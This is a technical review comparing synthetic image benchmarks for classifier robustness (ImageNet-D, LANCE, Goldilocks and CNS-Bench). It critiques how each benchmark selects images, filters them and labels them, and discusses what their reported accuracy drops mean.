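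LLaVA scores only 40.5% on textures and 36.3% on materials, below the 50% expected from guessing. CLIP ViT-L/14 misclassified every image in the set, and the wrong option in each question is the class it predicted. LLaVA uses the same image encoder, so it presumably tends to make the same mistakes, which can push its accuracy below chance.

The order of the options may also affect scores, because the prompt template lists the correct class first. Zhang and colleagues distribute a ready-made question for each image, and if those questions keep the template's order, a model that tends to pick the first option will score higher. Kisel and colleagues guard against this by repeating their multiple-choice tests with the options in different orders.

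They also show how much the format changes the result. In their four-option tests on ImageNet photographs, drawing the wrong answers from classes that a strong classifier tends to confuse lowered scores by 10–15% compared with choosing them at random. Multiple choice still gave higher scores than the alternatives. The alternative closest to ordinary classification puts all 1,000 class names in the prompt, which was too long for older models. If the model's reply isn't on the list, a text encoder maps it to the nearest class name. On photographs from 625 classes, GPT-4o scored 76.4% this way with the original labels, while SigLIP 2, a model similar in type to CLIP, scored up to 84.1%.

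Given the same list of classes, a good vision-language model scored lower than a good CLIP-style model on ordinary photographs. It would be surprising if MiniGPT-4 kept its 50-point lead over CLIP on ImageNet-D with the full list. This would be easy to test, since a list of 113 names is short enough for any current model.

### Data augmentation near the floor

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether training methods that help on ImageNet-C help on ImageNet-D. All five models in this comparison are ResNet-50s:

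| Training | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C mCE (lower is better) | ImageNet-D accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 65.8 | 81.7 | 10.2 |
| Stylized training | 63.4 | 78.5 | 8.8 |
| AugMix | 66.9 | 74.7 | 8.8 |
| ANT | 66.0 | 76.7 | 10.1 |
| DeepAugment | 66.5 | 70.3 | 9.4 |

Every method tested improves mean corruption error (mCE) on ImageNet-C, but none improves accuracy on ImageNet-D. The ImageNet-D paper concludes that ImageNet-C doesn't represent the real robustness of networks in its setting. The results seem to support the narrower claim that resisting blur and noise doesn't help with these particular images, but the ImageNet-D scores are too low to support the broader one.

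The main problem with comparing models at accuracies around 10% is that differences shrink near zero. AugMix's loss of 1.5 points is probably real, since with 4,835 images the standard error of each score is about 0.4 points. That loss is a 16% fall in the odds of a right answer, from 0.114 to 0.096. The same proportional fall in odds from an accuracy of 50% would take a model to 45.7%, which most readers would regard as a noticeable loss. Improvements would be compressed in the same way, and an improvement on images of medium difficulty would not show up, because selection had removed most of those images.

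One of the surrogates was an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, and it got every image in the set wrong. The baseline ResNet-50 gets 10.2% right, so it must differ from the surrogate in its weights or in how the images were prepared. The selection doesn't seem to have hurt the baseline much more than other ResNets, since its accuracy falls between that of ResNet-34 (9.7%) and ResNet-101 (12.6%). But all five models in the table share an architecture with a surrogate. A fairer test would compare the training methods on the unselected pool, or on a set selected by unrelated models.

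### Fine-tuning on the easy images

The generated images that the surrogates classified correctly did not go to waste. Zhang and colleagues used them as extra training data for a small network, ResNet-18, which had already trained on ImageNet for 90 epochs (passes through the data). They continued for ten more epochs at a low learning rate with three different training sets:

| Training set | ImageNet (%) | ObjectNet (%) | ImageNet-D (%) |
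|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 55.7 | 21.5 | 8.6 |
| ImageNet plus 111,098 extra copies of its own images | 59.8 | 24.8 | 10.4 |
| ImageNet plus 111,098 easy generated images | 56.6 | 26.1 | 27.9 |

The second row is a good control because its extra images match the generated ones in number per class. This separates the effect of extra training on those classes from the effect of the generated images themselves.

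Training on easy generated images raises accuracy on ImageNet-D by 19.3 points, above that of CLIP ViT-B/16. Zhang and colleagues think this suggests that seeing objects in many combinations of background, texture and material makes a model more robust. Results on ObjectNet's real photographs partly support this interpretation, since the model trained with generated images beats the control there by 1.3 points despite scoring 3.2 points lower on ImageNet.

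The other reading is that the network has mostly adapted to Stable Diffusion's images. The easy images and the test images came from the same generator, 113 classes and list of settings, so after fine-tuning, a knitted backpack is no longer unusual for this model. Relative to the control, the gain is 17.5 points on images from the same source and 1.3 on photographs. I find that ratio hard to reconcile with a general improvement in robustness, and I expect most of the 19 points come from fine-tuning on the same generator, the same settings or both.

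Telling these two explanations apart would take further training runs. Training on plain generated objects would show how much of the improvement comes from the generator's style alone, and testing on another generator's images would show whether the benefit of varied settings carries over. The 1.3-point gain on ObjectNet holds under either explanation, and it is still useful given that the images cost almost nothing to produce.

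### Scores from 2025 and 2026

ImageNet-D is far from saturated for models that choose among all its classes. *AIMv2 Outperforms CLIP on Synthetic Dataset ImageNet-D* (Sahota, 2025) tested two zero-shot models on all 4,835 images. CLIP ViT-B/32 scored 25.1%, and AIMv2, a newer model that learns by predicting the next piece of an image and then its caption, scored 41.9%. *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale, 2026) reported an average of 19.7% for a group of classifiers that included DINOv2 and SigLIP.

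AIMv2's 17-point lead over CLIP ViT-B/32 probably overstates how much better it is. AIMv2 is a larger network and isn't related to the surrogates, while CLIP shares its training data with three of them. Sahota's CLIP score is 3.5 points higher than the 21.6% that Zhang and colleagues report for the same model, possibly because Sahota had the models choose among the set's own labels and used slightly different code.

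The vision-language scores are the most out of date. All of those models appeared in 2023 or early 2024, so their scores of 50–73% on a two-option test are very weak evidence of how today's systems would do.

Newer results on ImageNet-D can be confused with results on an earlier, different test set that Rusak and colleagues (2022) gave the same name. That set has six kinds of image, including photographs, paintings, clip art and quick sketches, and none come from a generator. An EfficientNet-L2 had an error of 29.2% on its photographs, which would look like a breakthrough if mistaken for a result on the generated set.

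## LANCE and Goldilocks: test images made by rewriting captions

ImageNet-D can only test backgrounds, textures and materials from a fixed list. LANCE and Goldilocks don't need a list because a language model proposes changes by rewriting a caption. A diffusion model then turns the new caption into a picture. LANCE edits an existing photograph, while Goldilocks generates a new picture and repeats the process, adding something to the scene each time.

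### How LANCE edits a photograph

LANCE is short for language-guided counterfactual images, where a counterfactual is the picture a photograph would have been if one thing in it had been different. Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), in *LANCE*, show a photograph of huskies pulling a dog sled. A ResNet-50 recognises the sled, but not after the program has replaced the huskies with schnauzers. To make such a picture, the program

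1. describes the photograph in at least 20 words, using a captioning model called BLIP-2;
2. has a language model change one element of the caption, which can be the subject, the object, an adjective, the background or the domain (turning "a photo" into "a painting", for example);
3. discards the new caption if the changed words are too close in meaning to the class name, since changing "dog" to "cat" would make the label wrong;
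4. runs Stable Diffusion backwards from the photograph to find the noise from which the model can redraw it;
5. redraws the picture from that noise with the new caption, reusing some of the original's attention maps, which record how parts of the picture relate to one another and to the words;
6. checks the result with CLIP.

The language model is LLaMA-7B, which Prabhu and colleagues trained further on about 600 caption edits written by GPT-3.5. Step 5 must reuse enough of the original image to keep the rest of the picture intact, but not so much that it prevents the edit. The program therefore tries several settings and compares two directions in CLIP's embedding space, from the old image to the new one and from the old caption to the new one. It keeps a picture only if the two directions are similar and the picture matches the new caption better than the old one.

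### The drops on LANCE's images

The test data come from Hard ImageNet, 15 classes for which models are known to rely heavily on context, such as dog sled, swimming cap and space bar. Prabhu and colleagues started with 750 photographs and produced 781 edited images. Top-1 accuracy in per cent:

| Test images | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ConvNeXt | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 79.9 | 85.4 | 85.4 | 56.3 |
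| Reconstruction control | 79.9 | 85.4 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| One word replaced at random | 78.8 | 81.9 | 85.8 | 50.1 |
| LANCE | 74.0 | 79.0 | 81.2 | 48.3 |

In the reconstruction control, redrawing a photograph without edits changes accuracy by less than half a point. LANCE's edits lower accuracy by 4.2 to 8.0 points. Background edits change the models' confidence in the right class the most, followed by domain edits.

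Wrong labels could explain much of these small drops. In a study with 15 people and 50 images, the original label was still plausible for 95% of the edited pictures. One edit turned a typewriter into a stapler, which removed the space bar that the label names. If 5% of the images no longer fit their labels, ConvNeXt, with 85% accuracy, could lose about 4.3 points (0.05 × 85), slightly more than its whole drop. ResNet-50 could lose 4.0 of its 5.8 points this way. The real effect is probably smaller, since a model may still predict "space bar" from a desk and a sheet of paper. Prabhu and colleagues acknowledge the problem but consider such failures too rare to matter much, which is hard to accept when the drops are this small.

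The mix of classes also differs between the two sets. LANCE produced many more usable edits for some classes, such as swimming cap, than for others, such as hockey puck. Swimming cap was also one of the classes with the hardest edited images, so some of the drop may come from testing more swimming caps. Comparing each photograph only with its own edits would remove this effect.

LANCE is more convincing as a way to find weaknesses in particular classes. Prabhu and colleagues grouped similar edits and looked for groups that consistently changed a model's confidence. ResNet-50 was sensitive to the background colour behind howler monkeys and to whether sunglasses appeared in a photograph or a painting. They then applied the photo-to-painting edit to all 15 classes, and accuracy fell in every class except baseball player. Testing a weakness on new images in this way provides stronger evidence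 than a single striking example.

### The Goldilocks loop

Sivakumar and colleagues named their 2026 method the Goldilocks Zone because they want changes larger than pixel-level attacks but smaller than a jump from photographs to sketches. For the class "dragonfly", the loop runs as follows:

1. The starting caption is "a photo of a dragonfly".
2. GPT-6 Luna, a language model from OpenAI, writes ten variants. Each adds one subject (another thing in the scene), adjective (a visual property of the dragonfly) or context (a setting, weather or time of day), and each must keep the word "dragonfly".
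3. A second language model, Llama 3.1-8B, scores each caption's perplexity, a measure of how unexpected its words are. The program discards captions above 80.
4. SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion, draws one picture for each remaining caption.
5. OWL-ViT, an object detector that accepts any name as text, looks for a dragonfly. The program discards pictures in which it finds none. In the paper's example, one of these shows a dragonfly that is hard to make out against a turtle.
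6. A ResNet-50, the surrogate model, classifies the rest. The program picks the picture with the highest loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the ResNet-50 gives to "dragonfly".
7. The caption of that picture becomes the new starting point, and the loop repeats until it has made three additions.

In this example, the hardest first addition was "against a blurred pond background". The second round added "surrounded by tiny orbiting planets" and the third "perched on a porcelain teacup". Sivakumar and colleagues call the number of additions the depth.

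For classification, Goldilocks takes only the class name from the existing test set, so every dragonfly photograph leads to the same starting caption. Unlike LANCE, it therefore can't show how one change affects the classification of a particular photograph. But it is much faster, with three rounds taking 1.68 minutes of GPU time per image, compared with 19.35 minutes for a single LANCE edit.

### Accuracy on Goldilocks images

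Sivakumar and colleagues applied the loop to five classification datasets, covering ImageNet classes, food, car models, scenes and textures. Accuracy fell by about 45%. In a comparison on ImageNet classes, the average accuracy of four classifiers was 77.0% at depth one, 49.5% at depth two and 24.0% at depth three. Accuracy followed the same pattern with two other image generators, ending at 21–22%. The exact level at depth three is less certain, because a second comparison with apparently the same default settings gives 31.6%. The two comparisons may have used different images.

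They also tested vision-language models on visual question answering. Here the loop starts from a person's description of the photograph, and the answer to every question is a physical object. In one example, the question is which animal is in the picture, and the edits give the cow a crown. Accuracy fell by about 23%, and by 41% in the worst case.

The paper compares Goldilocks with seven earlier ImageNet test sets, using each set's classes. The target models averaged 27.13% accuracy on ImageNet-A and 22.62% on depth-three Goldilocks images of the same classes. For ImageNet-D, the figures were 19.69% and 11.77%. On the other five sets, including ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, Goldilocks was often already harder at depth one or two.

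Goldilocks, like ImageNet-D, selects images by a surrogate's errors, so a lower score doesn't make it the better test. ImageNet-D selects this way once and then has people remove bad images, while Goldilocks selects this way at every depth and relies on the detector alone.

It is also unclear how strongly selection affects the reported scores. The method should keep one picture per source photograph at each depth, but the ImageNet version has 54,008 pictures at depth one for 9,950 photographs, or about 5.4 each. These are presumably all the pictures that passed the detector. If the scores cover all of them, selection doesn't affect the scores at depth one and affects later ones only by determining which caption is used at the next depth. That would make the fall to 24% more impressive.

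As a control, Sivakumar and colleagues generated plain pictures from "a photo of a" plus the class name. Accuracy on these was at most about a point lower than on photographs, so they conclude that the added elements, not the synthetic look, cause the drop. That seems right for simple pictures, but an added element can lower accuracy in more than one way.

### When the added element is another ImageNet class

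To look for weaknesses that models share, Sivakumar and colleagues ran the search with six different surrogates. They counted how often all six found the same edit hardest, and then measured how it affected three zero-shot models that had taken no part in the selection:

| Added element | Images that all six found hardest | Change in zero-shot accuracy (points) | Matching ImageNet class |
|---|---|---|---|
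| Hot-air balloon | 569 | −11.9 | Balloon |
| Room | 353 | −2.2 | None |
| Telephone booth | 166 | −9.4 | Pay-phone |
| Chandelier | 114 | −2.4 | None |
| Ceiling | 78 | −3.0 | None |

They interpret the results as shared semantic vulnerabilities. The largest drops may have a simpler explanation, based on the last column, which is not in their paper. ImageNet has classes for balloons and pay-phones, and these two edits cause drops of 9 to 12 points. The three edits without a matching class cause drops of only 2 to 3 points. If a picture shows both a dragonfly and a hot-air balloon, "balloon" correctly describes something in it but counts as an error. The dragonfly's teacup has the same problem, since "cup" is also an ImageNet class.

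Accuracy also fell almost as much when the search could only add subjects as when it could use all three kinds of edit. Adjectives or contexts alone had smaller effects. Each round can add another object, so a depth-three picture may have several defensible answers.

The paper's human study could have measured this. Seven people looked at generated pictures and chose whether each contained the labelled object, the object the model had predicted, both or neither. Sivakumar and colleagues report only how well the answers agreed with the detector. The share of "both" answers among the models' errors would show how often a model was marked wrong for predicting an object that was in the picture. Future versions could avoid the problem by forbidding the language model from adding anything that has its own ImageNet class.

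### Low perplexity and plausible scenes

Goldilocks uses perplexity as a stand-in for plausibility. For a text of m tokens (words or parts of words),

PPL = exp[−(1/m) · (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₘ)]

where pᵢ is the probability that the language model gave to token i after reading the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1/80, the perplexity would be 80.

Because perplexity is an average over words, a caption can pass the filter even if one of its words is very unlikely. Suppose a caption has four words, three with a probability of 0.1 and one with a probability of 0.0001. Its perplexity is about 56, which is below the threshold of 80, so it passes. Adding ten more words at 0.1 lowers the perplexity to about 16. Goldilocks captions get longer at every depth while the threshold stays the same, so the filter probably becomes more lenient as the scenes become more crowded.

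Measurements on real text show the same effect of length. In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) used GPT-2 to score 2,786 passages from well-written Wikipedia articles. Many of those shorter than 25 tokens had perplexities between 100 and 1,000. A ten-token sentence about the emperor Nero scored 188, but only 61 when joined to the sentence before it. Deleting the final punctuation mark raised the average perplexity from 169 to 280. In *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (2022), adding a long string of nonsense words in front of a sensible sentence lowered its perplexity from 17.21 to 5.85.

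Length aside, language models are better at judging whether a sentence is typical than whether the event it describes is possible. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) tested models on pairs of sentences, one describing an unlikely event and the other an impossible one. In one pair, a car is given a parking ticket by an explorer (unlikely) or by a brake (impossible). When only the impossible sentence used a word related to the topic, every model tested on this comparison, including Llama 3, rated that sentence as more likely at least half the time, and larger models did no better.

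*Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), however, found that models separate possible from impossible events well in ordinary cases, though they are only moderately good at separating likely from unlikely ones. In both studies, the impossible sentences describe a lifeless thing acting like a person, which is different from an odd scene in a photograph. Perplexity can therefore probably remove garbled captions, but it is weak evidence that a scene could occur, since the caption with planets orbiting the dragonfly passed the filter.

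Replacing Llama with GPT-2 or a small Qwen model changed average accuracy at depth three by no more than 0.1 points. Sivakumar and colleagues see this as a sign of robustness, but it would also happen if the filter rejected very few captions. A run without the filter would distinguish between the two. From depth two on, the filter is the only explicit check on plausibility, because the instructions no longer require physically plausible edits and instead require a "highly distinct" element that distracts from the scene.

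An implausible scene doesn't make the label wrong. A person would recognise the dragonfly among the planets, and a good classifier should too. But the implausibility matters for the claim that Goldilocks finds failures close to ordinary photographs. Sivakumar and colleagues support that claim with a two-dimensional map of image features, in which their pictures lie between photographs and sketches. Such maps distort distances, and the generator's style can also move a picture away from photographs.

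Neither LANCE nor Goldilocks compares its generated images with real images of the same change, though that comparison would give stronger evidence. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) does this for medical scans, judging its generated images by how well their effect on a model matches that of a real shift.

### What the detector can confirm

The label depends on OWL-ViT finding the right object, and many ImageNet labels are very specific. One of the paper's examples is a Leonberger (a large dog breed) in a hat and sunglasses. *Zero-Shot Visual Classification with Guided Cropping* (2023) tested a version of OWL-ViT as a classifier on 919 ImageNet classes and reported 20.34% top-1 accuracy, compared with 63.62% for CLIP ViT-B/32. The model drew reasonable boxes around the objects but confused similar classes, for example calling a tiger shark a snoek, a fish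 of similar shape.

Similar detectors do even worse on dog breeds. *Vision-Language Model for Object Detection and Segmentation* (2025) tested several on 120 breeds without extra training. The best reached an average precision of 3.5%, which measures both finding and naming the object. OWL-ViT wasn't tested on breeds, but it may do somewhat better, since it beat most detectors in the same review's test of attributes such as colour and material.

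In Goldilocks, the detector only has to decide whether a Leonberger is present, not which of 120 breeds is shown. This task is easier but provides less protection, because a detector that barely distinguishes breeds will probably accept any large, shaggy dog as a Leonberger. If SDXL draws the wrong breed, the picture passes and a classifier that names the breed correctly loses a point. Generators do make such mistakes. *Gradient-Free Classifier Guidance for Diffusion Model Sampling* (2024) shows an older version of Stable Diffusion giving a titmouse, which is a bird, the features of a mouse. The plain-picture control offers some reassurance, because classifiers would be unlikely to match their accuracy on photographs if SDXL often drew the wrong class. But it is little evidence about captions with three added elements competing for space.

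Object detectors are less suited to texture and scene datasets, whose images have no single object to find. They are much better suited to visual question answering, where answers include "horse" and "cow", so the 23% drop on that task is less likely to come from wrong labels.

The human study gives a direct estimate of the detector's errors from 699 pictures generated without the detector step, about 100 per person. People and the detector agreed on 521 of them, or 75%. The detector rejected 99 pictures that contained the object and accepted 79 that didn't. The main text reports a recall of 84% (the share of valid pictures that the detector accepts), but the supplement calls the same figure precision (the share of accepted pictures that are valid). At least 13% of the accepted pictures were out-of-class, because the detector accepted at most 600 (the 79 plus all 521 agreements). If 84% is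 the precision, the share is 16%.

The search probably makes this worse, because selecting for errors favours out-of-class pictures, as it did for ImageNet-D. If 16% of accepted pictures are out-of-class and the errors are independent, 58% of groups of five contain at least one out-of-class picture (1 − 0.84⁵). That share would be lower if the errors clustered in a few classes. *DASH* (2025), which uses OWL-ViT's successor to check whether objects are present, found that most of its errors came from a few categories. Each round starts from the previous round's winning caption, so a caption that leads SDXL to leave out or hide the object can make every later picture unusable.

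Average accuracy at depth one is 77%, so out-of-class pictures can't be a large share of the scored images there. They could be much more common at depth three, where accuracy is 24%, but the human study pools all three depths. It would help to report the study's results separately by depth, and to set the detector's threshold from human judgements, as CNS-Bench does with its own filter for out-of-class images.

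## CNS-Bench: weather and style changes of increasing strength

ImageNet-D and LANCE either apply a change or leave it out, and Goldilocks adds one whole element at a time. A classifier that copes with a light dusting of snow may fail once the snow covers half the object, so CNS-Bench (Continuous Nuisance Shift Benchmark) measures accuracy as a shift gets stronger. Dünkel and colleagues use Stable Diffusion 2.0 to generate the same scene six times from the same starting noise, once without the shift and five times with the shift at steadily increasing strength.

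### A learned word for each class

Such a series can isolate the effect of snow only if the picture without snow resembles an ImageNet photograph. Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) showed in *Dataset Interfaces* that images from an ordinary prompt can differ greatly from ImageNet's. They asked Stable Diffusion for "a photo of a plate in the grass", and a ResNet-50 classified only 2% of the results correctly. The errors came mostly from the plates being empty rather than from the grass. ImageNet's plates usually have food on them, while almost all of Stable Diffusion's were empty. With plates that looked like ImageNet's, moving them to the grass lowered accuracy from 90% to 75%, whereas emptying them lowered it to 6%. The team also photographed real plates, with and without food, to confirm the cause.

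To get plates that look like ImageNet's, Vendrow and colleagues used textual inversion, which teaches the generator a new word. For a class such as "plate", the program invents a word S with its own embedding v, and then

1. takes a training photograph of a plate and adds noise;
2. has the diffusion model predict the noise, given the prompt "a photo of a S";
3. adjusts v to make the prediction more accurate, and leaves every weight of the model as it was.

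After 3,000 such steps, S stands for a plate as it appears in ImageNet. A user can then write "a photo of a S in the snow". Vendrow and colleagues released learned words for all 1,000 classes.

Dünkel and colleagues tested learned words on 100 randomly chosen classes. Compared with ordinary class names, the learned words lowered the FID to ImageNet from 33.8 to 27.1 and raised ResNet-50's accuracy on unshifted pictures from 68% to 74%. However, they also reproduce ImageNet's biases. If every generated plate has food on it, the test won't reveal that a classifier fails on empty plates unless someone prompts for empty ones.

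Vendrow and colleagues used their words to test 23 shifts. Models that were more accurate on unshifted pictures also tended to do better when the background changed, but higher accuracy helped less when the lighting changed. Each shift was still either present or absent, rather than varying in strength.

### Making the snow heavier

For gradual changes, Dünkel and colleagues adapted a method from *Concept Sliders* (2023). It uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds a small trained correction to a model's large weight matrices. The correction to each matrix is the product of two thin ones, so it needs few numbers. For a matrix of 1,000 × 1,000 weights, a correction of rank 4 takes 8,000 numbers instead of a million. With θ for the original weights, the new weights are

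θ* = θ + s · θ_LoRA

where the scale s sets the strength. If a weight is 0.50 and its correction is 0.02, the weight becomes 0.52 at s = 1 and 0.55 at s = 2.5. CNS-Bench uses scales from 0 to 2.5 in steps of 0.5.

Training aims for

p_θ*(X | c) ∝ p_θ(X | c) · p_θ(X | c₊)^η

where X is a picture, c is the class, c₊ is the class with the shift ("bison in heavy snow") and η is a fixed weight. Pictures that fit both descriptions become more likely. In practice, the program takes the original model's noise predictions for the two descriptions and combines them. It then trains the correction until the model makes the combined prediction from the class name alone. Dünkel and colleagues trained a separate correction for each class and shift, because snow settles differently on a bison and a mailbox. That made 1,400 corrections and took about 2,000 hours of GPU time.

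The correction stays off for the first quarter of the noise removal because a diffusion model settles the layout of a picture early and fills in surfaces and detail later. If the correction were active from the start, a higher s could turn the bison around or change its shape, and a drop in accuracy might then come from the new pose. With 100 steps, the program uses the original weights for the first 25 and the corrected weights for the other 75. *FreeSliders* (2025) describes the same switch as a setting of the slider method. Dünkel and colleagues also tried a simpler approach, shifting the prompt's embedding towards the snowy description, but the layout still sometimes changed and some classes produced unrealistic pictures.

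The scale is more reliable on average than for any single picture. When Dünkel and colleagues raised s by 0.5, CLIP's score for how well the picture matched the shift rose in 73% of cases. People found the shift clearly visible in 24% of pictures at scale 1, 49% at 1.5, 76% at 2 and 84% at 2.5. Results at scale 1 therefore mostly describe pictures that have hardly changed. The same s also does not guarantee equally heavy snow for two classes. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen and Hu, 2025) related strength to perception more carefully, comparing networks with 7,718 people on 14 common image corruptions. A similar study of the sliders would show whether people also start to fail at scale 2.5.

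### Removing pictures that no longer show the class

A strong weather or style change can make the original object unrecognisable. Dünkel and colleagues built a labelled collection of snow and cartoon pictures, starting from scenes that were recognisable without the shift. Software accepted the easy cases, and 14 graduate students labelled the remaining 2,700 or so. At scale 1, 98% of the pictures still showed their class, but at scale 2.5, the highest, only 71% did. Unless the other 29% are filtered out, a classifier could lose 29 percentage points of accuracy at that scale for failing to name a class that is no longer visible.

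The CNS-Bench filter uses CLIP and DINOv2 to make four comparisons:

- CLIP compares the picture with the text "A picture of a" plus the class name.
- CLIP compares it with the same text plus the name of the shift.
- CLIP compares its image features with those of the unshifted picture.
- DINOv2 does the same with its own image features.

Each comparison yields a cosine similarity, which is higher when two embeddings point in similar directions. The filter removes a picture if at least two of the four similarities are too low. Dünkel and colleagues set each threshold so that the test would catch more than 90% of out-of-class pictures on its own. They then compared the filter with one that uses CLIP's text similarity alone, as earlier work did:

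| Filter | Out-of-class pictures removed | Valid pictures wrongly removed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP text similarity | 90% | 36% | 65% |
| All four tests | 88% | 12% | 88% |

The new filter catches about the same share of bad pictures as the CLIP filter but removes far fewer good ones. This matters because the good pictures a filter removes tend to be the hard ones. Suppose 100 foggy pictures all show a fox, and a classifier recognises 80 of them. If the filter wrongly removes 20 pictures, 15 of which the classifier had missed, accuracy rises from 80% to 94% (75 out of 80), and the fog looks almost harmless. The errors overlap because thick fog makes the fox hard for CLIP to recognise too. In Dünkel and colleagues' test, ResNet-50's accuracy fell less on the CLIP-filtered pictures than on the human-labelled ones, while its accuracy curve with the new filter was close to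 the one for human-labelled pictures.

*Dataset Interfaces* filtered its pictures by CLIP text similarity, checking separately for the object and the shift. The filter kept 73.2% of the snow pictures, 59.3% of the fog pictures and 48.3% of the rain pictures. Some of the rejected rain pictures presumably showed no rain. CNS-Bench has no such check for the shift, which helps explain why so many of its pictures at low scales look unshifted.

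The filter wrongly removes 12% of valid pictures, and these errors add up because Dünkel and colleagues evaluate a scene only if its pictures at all six scales are valid. If the errors were independent, a scene with five valid shifted pictures would lose at least one of them 47% of the time (1 − 0.88⁵). Errors within a series are surely related, so the true share is lower, but the rule still favours scenes in which the object is easy to see. Of the 420,000 generated pictures, 192,168 remained. ResNet-50 correctly classifies 91% of the unshifted ones, compared with 80% of ImageNet's evaluation photographs, partly because the 100 selected classes are easier than the full 1,000.

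The labels look accurate. When people checked 300 random pictures from the finished set, they found three (1%) that didn't show their labeled class. For Goldilocks, the share is at least 13%.

### Failure points and relative corruption error

A series of pictures makes it possible to ask when a classifier first goes wrong. For a scene X(s) with class c, and a classifier f, the failure point is

s_fail = min{s : f(X(s)) ≠ c}

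If a model recognises a fox up to scale 1.5, misses it at 2 and recognises it again at 2.5, the failure point is 2. CNS-Bench uses only six scales, so it can only locate this point to the nearest 0.5. Counting the failure points at each scale shows whether a model degrades gradually or suddenly.

Failures accumulate gradually under snow, whereas most failures under the cartoon style occur at about scale 1.5. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that classifiers may start to predict "comic book", which is an ImageNet class. If so, some of these errors are reasonable descriptions of the picture. Hot-air balloons cause the same problem for Goldilocks. Counting the wrong predictions by class would show how many errors are of this kind.

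To summarise each model in one number, Dünkel and colleagues use relative corruption error (rCE), the version of Hendrycks and Dietterich's score that subtracts errors on unshifted images. With E(s) as the error at scale s,

rCE = Σₛ [E(s) − E(0)] for the model ÷ Σₛ [E(s) − E(0)] for AlexNet

They compute this for each shift and average the results. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 1. If a model's error rises by 0, 1, 4, 8 and 14 points at the five scales, a total of 27, and AlexNet's rises by a total of 40, the model's rCE is 27 ÷ 40 ≈ 0.68. Because the measure counts only the increase in error, a model that was inaccurate from the start can still score well.

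### How the models compare

The full set has 14 shifts. Eight are styles, such as cartoon, painting, tattoo and plush toy, and six are weather or air conditions, namely snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm. Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 models on it. Five of them were trained on ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes and have roughly comparable numbers of parameters (accuracy in per cent, averaged over all shifts):

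| Model | No shift | Scale 1.5 | Scale 2.5 | Corruption error | rCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMamba-B | 91 | 89 | 80 | 0.371 | 0.574 |
| DeiT3-B | 91 | 88 | 79 | 0.396 | 0.610 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 93 | 89 | 79 | 0.359 | 0.686 |
| ResNet-152 | 89 | 85 | 73 | 0.498 | 0.790 |
| ViT-B | 87 | 82 | 69 | 0.569 | 0.926 |

Dünkel and colleagues conclude that state space models, represented by VMamba, are more robust than transformers and convolutional networks. The table only weakly supports this. VMamba, DeiT3 and ConvNeXt are within a point of one another at both shifted scales, and VMamba beats ConvNeXt on rCE largely because ConvNeXt's starting accuracy is two points higher. ConvNeXt is the best of the five models on plain corruption error, which doesn't subtract the starting error. ConvNeXt and DeiT3 also switch order in the supplement, where they correct for ImageNet accuracy.

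The rCE gap between DeiT3 and ViT is much clearer. At 0.316, it is nearly three times the gap between VMamba and ConvNeXt. Both are vision transformers of the same size, and DeiT3 differs mainly in its more modern training recipe. As on ImageNet-E, the training recipe can matter more than the architecture.

Within the DeiT3 family, rCE falls from 0.747 for the small version to 0.574 for the large one, then rises slightly to 0.582 for the largest. Dünkel and colleagues attribute the improvement to the larger models' higher ImageNet accuracy. After they controlled for ImageNet accuracy, having more parameters was no longer associated with higher accuracy under shift.

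The main argument for using several scales is that model rankings change with severity. Under the painting style, ViT loses less accuracy than the other architectures at low scales and more at high ones. ConvNeXt's failures under this style rise sharply at scale 1.5, while DeiT3's increase gradually. Under the cartoon style, the order stays the same at every scale. Dünkel and colleagues treat two models as different when their one-standard-error intervals don't overlap. This standard is lenient, and with 14 shifts and several scales, some apparent ranking changes will be due to chance. Rankings at low scales are also based on images that mostly don't show the shift clearly. Still, rankings also change with severity under ImageNet-C's contrast changes, whose strength is exactly controlled, so the general point seems sound.

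Dünkel and colleagues also find that self-supervised pre-training, in which a model first learns from images without labels, improves robustness more than supervised pre-training on a larger dataset. They compared versions of ViT-B that all finished with training on ImageNet's labels:

| Pre-training | rCE |
|---|---|
| None beyond labelled ImageNet | 0.926 |
| Labelled ImageNet with about 22,000 classes | 0.722 |
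| MAE, self-supervised | 0.732 |
| MoCo v3, self-supervised | 0.669 |
| DINO, self-supervised | 0.636 |

MAE doesn't beat pre-training on the larger labelled dataset, so only MoCo v3 and DINO support the claim. The DINO score needs checking, because the supplement gives 0.676 instead of 0.636. It also lists the same 84% accuracy for DINO at scales 2 and 2.5, although every other model loses at least three points between them. Supervised DeiT3-B, with an rCE of 0.610, also beats all three self-supervised models without any extra data. The comparison shows that a plain supervised ViT-B is a weak baseline, but it is poor evidence that labels in pre-training make a model less robust.

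CLIP and DINOv2 have the lowest, and therefore best, scores in the study. CLIP ViT-L/14 reaches 0.228 and the large DINOv2 0.349, while the best other model, the largest MAE, reaches 0.542. Both were trained on far more images than ImageNet contains. But the filter also used CLIP and DINOv2 to decide which pictures to keep, so it tended to remove those that these networks recognized poorly. ImageNet-D did the reverse, removing the pictures that CLIP got right. Scores on the human-labelled collection would show how much the filter helps CLIP and DINOv2.

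The diffusion classifier did worse than the other types of classifier. It picks the class whose label lets a diffusion model most accurately predict the noise added to an image. On a smaller set of snow and cartoon pictures, its accuracy fell by 10.6 points on average, compared with 7 for ViT and 5 for MAE.

### Comparison with real pictures

To test how realistic their pictures were, Dünkel and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on an equal mix of those pictures and ImageNet's. Its accuracy on ImageNet-R rose from 27.3% to 37.6%, while its ImageNet accuracy fell from 80.2% to 78.1%. People made the paintings, toys and tattoos in ImageNet-R, so the generated styles must have something in common with real ones. The result is only weak evidence about weather, though, and Dünkel and colleagues did not compare it with training on unshifted generated pictures.

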